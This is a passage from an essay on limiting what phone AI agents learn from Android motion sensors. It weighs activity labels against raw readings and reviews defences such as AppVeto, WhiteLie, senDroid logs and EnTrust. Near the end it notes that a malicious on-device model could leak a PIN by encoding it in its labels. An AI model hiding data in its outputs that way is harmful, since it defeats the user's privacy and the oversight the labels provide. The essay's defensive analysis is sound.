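If the prompt applied only to agents, a spy could still read the sensors by publishing a game. The prompt would mainly restrain legitimate companies that collect whatever their agents might find useful. Android would also have to define an agent carefully, or developers could avoid the prompt by calling their agent something else.

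How an agent should ask for permission remains unsettled. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found considerable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual methods don't suit agents because nobody knows at installation which data a future task will need, and constant prompts defeat the purpose of an agent that works on its own.

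They propose software that predicts the user's decisions instead. Using the choices of 205 people, their program was right 85% of the time, and 67% of the time for someone whose earlier choices it didn't have. This is a poor fit for motion sensors because the program learns from people's past decisions. Most people have never had to think about whether an app should read their accelerometer, so the program would learn their misunderstandings along with their preferences.

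One prompt is enough for raw motion readings. An agent could start without them and ask when the user first requests a feature that needs them. The user would then have a concrete reason to say yes, and would lose only that feature by refusing.

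## Which sensor streams should an agent get, and in what form?

Most tasks people give a phone agent require only a conclusion about movement, such as "driving", not the raw sensor readings. An agent should therefore get these derived events by default, and raw readings at a low sampling rate only while the user is doing something that needs them. It should never get the high-rate gyroscope readings that some phones pass on with camera pictures. Researchers have built most of the tools for enforcing such rules, but they tested several on old phones, and nobody appears to have tried them on a current AI agent.

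### How much data does one task need?

Suppose a user asks an agent to silence her phone whenever she drives. The agent could read the accelerometer and work out for itself when the car is moving. With three axes, 16 bits per number and 200 readings a second, it would receive

$$3 \times 16 \times 200 = 9{,}600 \text{ bits per second}$$

The operating system could instead do that work and give the agent one of eight activity labels each minute. Picking one of eight takes at most 3 bits, so the agent would receive no more than

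$$\frac{\log_2 8}{60} = 0.05 \text{ bits per second}$$

A whole day of labels comes to 4,320 bits, which is less data than half a second of raw readings.

Much of a raw stream is noise, so anyone reading it could learn less than its 9,600 bits suggest. For one sentence played on one phone, Ji and colleagues estimated that gyroscope readings at 200 Hz could carry about 354 bits of information a second. That is still around 7,000 times what the labels can hold.

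The limit on the label applies to every reader, however good its software. If $S$ is a private fact and $L$ is the label, then

$$I(S;L) \le H(L) \le 3 \text{ bits}$$

where $I(S;L)$ is what the label reveals about the fact and $H(L)$ is all the information in the label. Nobody will ever recover a sentence from the word "driving".

But a four-digit PIN contains only 13.3 bits, so five labels could encode one if somebody designed them to. The operating system must therefore fix the list of labels and prevent agents from defining their own. Even a label that wasn't designed to leak a secret can be sensitive. For example, a partner or an insurer could care a great deal about "driving" at three in the morning.

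In this example the agent doesn't need the labels either. It could set a rule in the operating system, "silence the phone while driving", and never learn when the user drives, as long as it also can't check whether the phone is silent.

### Raw readings, noise and labels

Full-rate raw readings give the user no protection, and when Android 12 capped the sampling rate, few of the apps that had used full-rate readings asked to keep them.

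A 200 Hz cap on sensor readings breaks almost nothing and protects whole spoken sentences, but it leaves spoken digits, typing and routes exposed. In touchtone tests by Bolton and colleagues, filtering out fast vibrations before discarding readings worked much better than discarding readings alone, so the phone should also apply that filter first.

Adding noise to sensor readings is a possible compromise, but the right amount is hard to choose. In a 2019 review of defenses, *AppVeto*, by Osman, Mannan and colleagues, points out that nobody knows how much noise will defeat an attack and still leave the readings useful. With too much noise, a step counter will miscount. Slogger, an earlier design, tried to solve this by measuring a few of the user's taps and adding random noise within the range they produced.

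Noise also averages out. If each reading has independent noise of size $\sigma$, the average of $n$ readings has noise of only

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

An app can reduce the noise added to sensor readings to a tenth by aligning and averaging 100 strides. Noise is therefore a poor defense for repeated activities such as walking, but a better one for a PIN typed once. It worked well enough against calibration fingerprints because the steps between sensor values that it had to hide were tiny.

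Derived events give the agent no raw data at all. They also suit language models, which interpret motion readings much worse than trained classifiers do. An agent that gets the operating system's label will probably be right more often than one that reads the accelerometer itself. Derived events are less flexible, though, because an agent can't use a movement that the operating system doesn't label.

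There is much less evidence on what activity labels reveal as they accumulate. Yang and colleagues built profiles mostly from other data, so their results don't settle the question. Someone should test how much an agent can learn from a month of activity labels alone.

### Blocking and faking readings

The strictest option is to supply no sensor readings, at least for a while. Osman and colleagues designed AppVeto to let a sensitive app block other apps' access to sensors. While a bank's login page is on the screen, for example, no other app would receive accelerometer readings. The bank app's developer lists the sensors to block in the same file that declares the app's permissions, so the user doesn't have to decide anything.

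In their test, a background app's accelerometer readings stopped while the protected app was on the screen. A typing attack can't work without those readings, so the result is convincing even without a measurement of the attack's accuracy. The side effect was modest, since logging in while walking took about 30 seconds and a step counter would miss about 40 steps in that time. Processor use rose by 0.4 percentage points on a Pixel 3 and 5.3 on a much older Nexus 4, and the researchers expect a version built into Android to use less.

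The prototype intercepted only requests made through Android's usual programming interface, so Skype, which used another route, kept recording from the microphone. Building the block into Android would close that gap. A malicious app could also abuse the veto to make other apps malfunction, so Osman and colleagues let only the app on the screen use it and set a time limit.

AppVeto only works if developers know their app needs protection, and many don't think about motion sensors. The AppVeto paper mentions that Android could instead block the sensors for background apps whenever it detects a password prompt. This rule is better for agents because it covers every app on the phone, but it suits typing more than speech. A login lasts half a minute, while a speakerphone call can last an hour, and a fitness tracker would miss every step taken during the call.

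Some apps crash or stop working when the phone refuses them data. *WhiteLie* (Yadav, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving them false data instead. It was tested on GyroSec, an app that records accelerometer and gyroscope readings to predict where the user is touching the screen. When WhiteLie replaced the readings with a constant value, GyroSec's accuracy fell from 81.22% to 5.36%. A constant carries no information about touches, so the remaining accuracy was presumably due to chance.

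The team also used 70 ordinary apps for 20 minutes each on a Samsung phone while replacing many kinds of data, and none of them crashed. WhiteLie supplied false data for 78% of the 678 permissions that the apps requested, and the apps never used the rest during the test. Battery drain rose by about 2.5%. Running for 20 minutes without a crash doesn't show that an app was still useful, since a step counter that gets a constant signal will keep running without counting any steps.

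WhiteLie's log also showed that 12 of the 30 apps examined after Google removed them from its store read sensors in the background, which is more relevant to agents. One was a bus-driving game that needs the accelerometer and gyroscope only while someone is playing. The log doesn't show what these apps did with the readings. WhiteLie gave the apps real readings while they were on the screen and false ones while they were in the background.

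False readings create a security problem. Some systems recognize a phone's owner by the way the phone moves, and Yadav and colleagues warn that an attacker could fool such a system by replaying the owner's movements. An agent might also act on a false reading, for instance by turning the ringer back on because the user appears to have stopped driving. Since an agent can handle a refusal, the operating system should tell it that the data is unavailable, and fake readings only for apps that won't run otherwise.

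### A proposal for each stream

The table proposes the least revealing form of each sensor stream that would still serve a reasonable request. It assumes that an agent should get data for a task, not in case it proves useful later, and that the operating system should do the analysis wherever a short answer is enough. Readers could dispute both judgments.

| Stream | Best-supported inference | A legitimate use by an agent | Least revealing form that serves it | Strength of the evidence |
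|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer and gyroscope | Typed digits; speech from the phone's own loudspeaker | Silencing the phone while the user drives | A rule that the operating system carries out, or "driving started" and "driving stopped" | Strong for both inferences |
| Magnetometer | Which app or website is open | Walking directions | A rounded compass heading every two seconds, while the map is on the screen | Good for the inference; nobody has tested the rounded heading |
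| Barometer | Routes, in combination with other data | A warning that the weather is changing | Pressure once an hour, rounded to 100 pascals | Thin |
| Light sensor | Typed PINs, mostly in combination with other sensors | Replying by voice when the user is outdoors in bright sun | "Dark", "indoor" or "bright", on request | Thin |
| Step and activity events | Daily routine | Answering "How far did I walk this week?" | Daily totals, with consent | Thin for events alone |
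| Sensor data in camera output | Sentences from the phone's own loudspeaker | None that the ordinary sensor interface can't serve | Nothing | One study, but of 50 phones |

Magnetometer data is the hardest to reduce to a safe form. The interval is two seconds because the attack by Matyunin and colleagues became impractical only below one reading a second. Rounding the heading to the nearest 10 degrees would hide small disturbances, but Oberhuber and colleagues moved a compass needle by about 30 degrees by running a heavy workload on the phone. A rounded heading could therefore still reveal that the phone is busy, though probably not which website is responsible.

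Rounding barometer readings to the nearest 100 pascals, or about 8 meters of height, hides most single-floor changes. Hourly readings are too infrequent to trace the hills along a drive. Both choices are cautious guesses, because the results in *PinMe* don't isolate the barometer's contribution.

The light sensor may deserve more concern than the table suggests. Osman and colleagues cite a 2014 attack that used it to find the right PIN within five guesses 65% of the time. The attack relied on small changes in brightness as the phone tilted, so it would get almost no useful data if the agent could read only three brightness levels, and only on request.

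### Where the limits have to sit

A cap is fully effective only if it covers every route to the sensor, as the readings in camera data showed. Ji and colleagues propose that Google classify sensor data by what it measures and by its sampling rate and precision, regardless of which part of the phone delivers it. They also propose that Google check this in the compatibility tests that phones must pass.

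Each reader also needs its own sampling rate, so that one app can't speed up another's readings by using the camera. The camera study found that this effect undermines even the microphone switch. On three of the four phones that have the switch, opening the camera with the microphone off raised a second app's rate from about 200 readings a second to between 400 and 500.

Giving every reader a separate rate would fix this, but it would also break ARMOUR, the app that Long and colleagues used to detect sensor use, because ARMOUR depends on the same kind of spillover. Outside researchers would lose one of their few ways to monitor sensor use, so Google should provide an official log of sensor use when it makes this change.

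The microphone rule should apply when a user denies the microphone to a single agent as well as when they turn it off for every app, because they have made the same choice about that agent. Slowing the agent's motion readings to 200 Hz would not be enough, since a program can still recognize many spoken digits at that rate. The agent should get only events, or at least no raw readings while the loudspeaker is playing. AuDroid, an earlier design described by Osman and colleagues, is a precedent for the second option. It stops one app from using the microphone while another uses the loudspeaker.

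### A log of what the agent read

In *senDroid*, Han, Cao and colleagues (2020) built a log that covers the whole phone. For motion sensors, it records which app asked for readings, at what rate and for how long. It doesn't measure the amount of data, but rate and duration give a good estimate. For example, an agent that reads at 50 Hz for three hours takes 540,000 readings.

senDroid monitors requests at a low level, so an app can't escape it by avoiding Android's usual programming interface or by downloading new code after installation. The researchers took five pictures with an app made for secret photography, and all five fell within the periods of camera use that senDroid recorded. For three games that use motion sensors, its start and stop times differed by 2 to 4 seconds from those a person noted, which the researchers attribute to the animations before and after each game. senDroid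 slowed picture-taking by 8% and the phone as a whole by about 1%.

They then ran it on 1,489 popular apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. In the two minutes after launch, 7.7% of the Google Play apps and 11.9% of the Chinese ones used motion or environmental sensors. Long and colleagues later found that about 42% of apps did so on a newer phone, although they looked at fewer sensors and waited only 15 seconds. The two studies tested different apps by different methods, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that sensor use has become more common.

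Of the apps that used any sensor in the background, including GPS, 77% did so through another company's code. An agent's log should therefore name both the agent and the component that read the sensor. It should also record the task the reading was for, because three hours of gyroscope data would make sense for "track my hike" but not for "order dinner".

senDroid needed full control of the phone to install, and the team tested it on Android 4.2.2. As a product for ordinary users, it would have to come from Google or the manufacturer.

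### Access that ends with the task

Most permissions last until the user revokes them, which few people remember to do. Roesner developed an alternative called user-driven access control, in which the operating system infers permission from what the user does in an app. Tapping a button to start a hike could give the agent motion readings until the user ends the hike, without a separate prompt.

This works less well when the user isn't touching the phone. Roesner noted the same problem in augmented reality, where apps need sensors for long periods with little explicit input, and proposed taking the rules from objects in the surroundings. A time limit is simpler for a standing request such as silencing the phone. The agent's access could lapse after a month unless the user renews it. None of these measures erases what the agent has already read, and the phone can't delete readings from a company's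 server.

Agents also complicate permissions by using other apps. If an agent opens a camera app to take a picture, and the camera app also records the user's location, it isn't obvious which program should have requested permission. *Regulating Access to System Sensors in Cooperating Programs* (Petracca, Grossklags and colleagues, 2018) presents EnTrust, a system that traces each sensor request back through the chain of apps to the user's original command and asks the user to approve the whole chain. In the camera example, the prompt names the command, the agent, the camera app and everything the app would record.

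The researchers tested it with 44 people, who asked voice assistants to do three tasks that each contained a hidden attack. The table shows how many of those who had not been told to expect an attack fell for it.

| Hidden attack | Android's usual permissions | EnTrust |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant captures the screen while creating a note | 9 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| A camera app records sound and location with a selfie | 9 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
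| A fake banking command lets another app photograph a check | 8 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

Among people who had been warned, six of 11 still fell for each attack with the usual permissions, and none did with EnTrust. The attacks succeeded mainly because Android prompts only once. Most of those fooled had given the app permission earlier, for something harmless, and saw no prompt when the attack came. The final version of the work, *EnTrust* (Petracca, Sun and colleagues, 2019), reports a similar improvement.

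EnTrust's extra prompts were bearable in a week-long test in which nine people used it with ten ordinary apps and five assistants. The ordinary apps needed no more approvals than before, while each assistant needed three or four instead of one. All the prompts came in the first three days. EnTrust also ran 1,000 popular apps without a failure.

It is unclear how well this would carry over to a modern agent. EnTrust covers the camera, microphone, location and screen, and it assumes that every sensor request follows from something the user has just done. That assumption fails for an agent that acts on its own initiative. Today's agents can also combine apps in new ways for each request, which would create new chains and more prompts. EnTrust at first treated "take a selfie" and "take a picture of me" as different commands, so the researchers added a database of synonyms.

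### Would useful features disappear?

Some tasks need raw sensor data, but fewer than it might seem. One is finding out why a washing machine shakes. A drum spinning at 1,200 revolutions a minute turns 20 times a second, so any sampling rate above 40 Hz captures the rotation. Another is checking whether a shelf is level, which takes a handful of readings. A 50 Hz stream that lasts while the agent is on the screen would serve both.

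That stream could still leak typing, since Aviv and colleagues inferred PINs at similar rates. Blocking the sensors whenever a password prompt is open would remove most of that risk. It wouldn't interfere with a task like measuring a washing machine, because the user wouldn't be doing that while logging in to a bank.

The main loss from giving an agent only labels such as "walking" and "still" is in uses that nobody has thought of yet. For example, an agent might notice the early signs of an illness in months of raw readings, but it could not do so from the labels. People who want this should be able to allow it through a prompt that explains the purpose, but it is a weak reason to give every agent raw readings by default.

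### Is this fair to rival assistants?

Google could use privacy as an excuse to give competitors less access than Gemini gets. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that rivals need operating-system access equivalent to the platform owner's, and that they won't get it without regulation. Home Assistant's *A big win for Android interoperability* (2026), written by a developer whom the Commission consulted, welcomes the July decision because it opens features such as ambient sensor access "on equal terms". Google, however, said that deep access for outside apps could lead to a security catastrophe, according to *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026).

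Limiting the form of the data can satisfy both sides if the limits also apply to Gemini. If Gemini gets only the event "driving started" and not the raw stream, a rival that gets the same event has equal access. The decision requires equal access but, judging by the Commission's explanation, doesn't stop Google from reducing its own access.

Such limits are also easier to verify than the conditions Google may now set for certifying rivals. Wolters Kluwer notes that, in an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission refused to accept distrust of other companies as a justification because trust is subjective and outsiders can't check it. Checking a sampling rate or a list of eight labels doesn't require judging trust. A competitor can measure what it receives, compare that with the documentation, and complain to the Commission if they differ.

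The case is harder when a rival believes it can recognize driving better than Google does, because it could never prove this with only Google's labels. The European Commission requires Google to let rivals run their own AI models on the phone under the same conditions as Google's. In principle, a rival's model could read the raw stream in a sealed part of the phone, without internet access, and pass only a label to the assistant. But a malicious model could leak a PIN in five minutes by encoding it in its labels. Somebody would have to inspect the model, which again raises the question of who can be trusted to do so. A more modest solution is to let rivals propose new labels and have Google add them for everyone.

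### Trusting the operating system's maker

Derived events move the analysis from the agent to the operating system, so the user has to trust Google, Apple or the phone's manufacturer. Every reading already passes through these companies' software, so they get no new data, but their honesty matters more, especially when the company also sells an assistant.

The most useful safeguard is to treat Gemini, Google's own assistant, as a separate reader that gets its labels through the same interface as ChatGPT and appears in the same log. If Gemini could read the raw stream through a private route, the restrictions on everyone else would protect Google's position more than the user's privacy.

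Manufacturers also need to be monitored, because their software leaked gyroscope readings through the camera. Their part of the system is the hardest to inspect. Han and colleagues could read the standard code for the camera and microphone on their test phone, but the code that runs the motion sensors wasn't public, so they had to monitor requests at a higher layer of the software. A log written by the operating system can't reveal a route that the manufacturer has hidden or overlooked. *Ditio* (Mirzamohammadi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) addresses how to make sensor audits trustworthy, both on phones and on devices such as home assistants and wall-mounted cameras. Google could start more simply by letting independent researchers compare its log with the readings the sensor delivers, on phones from every large manufacturer.
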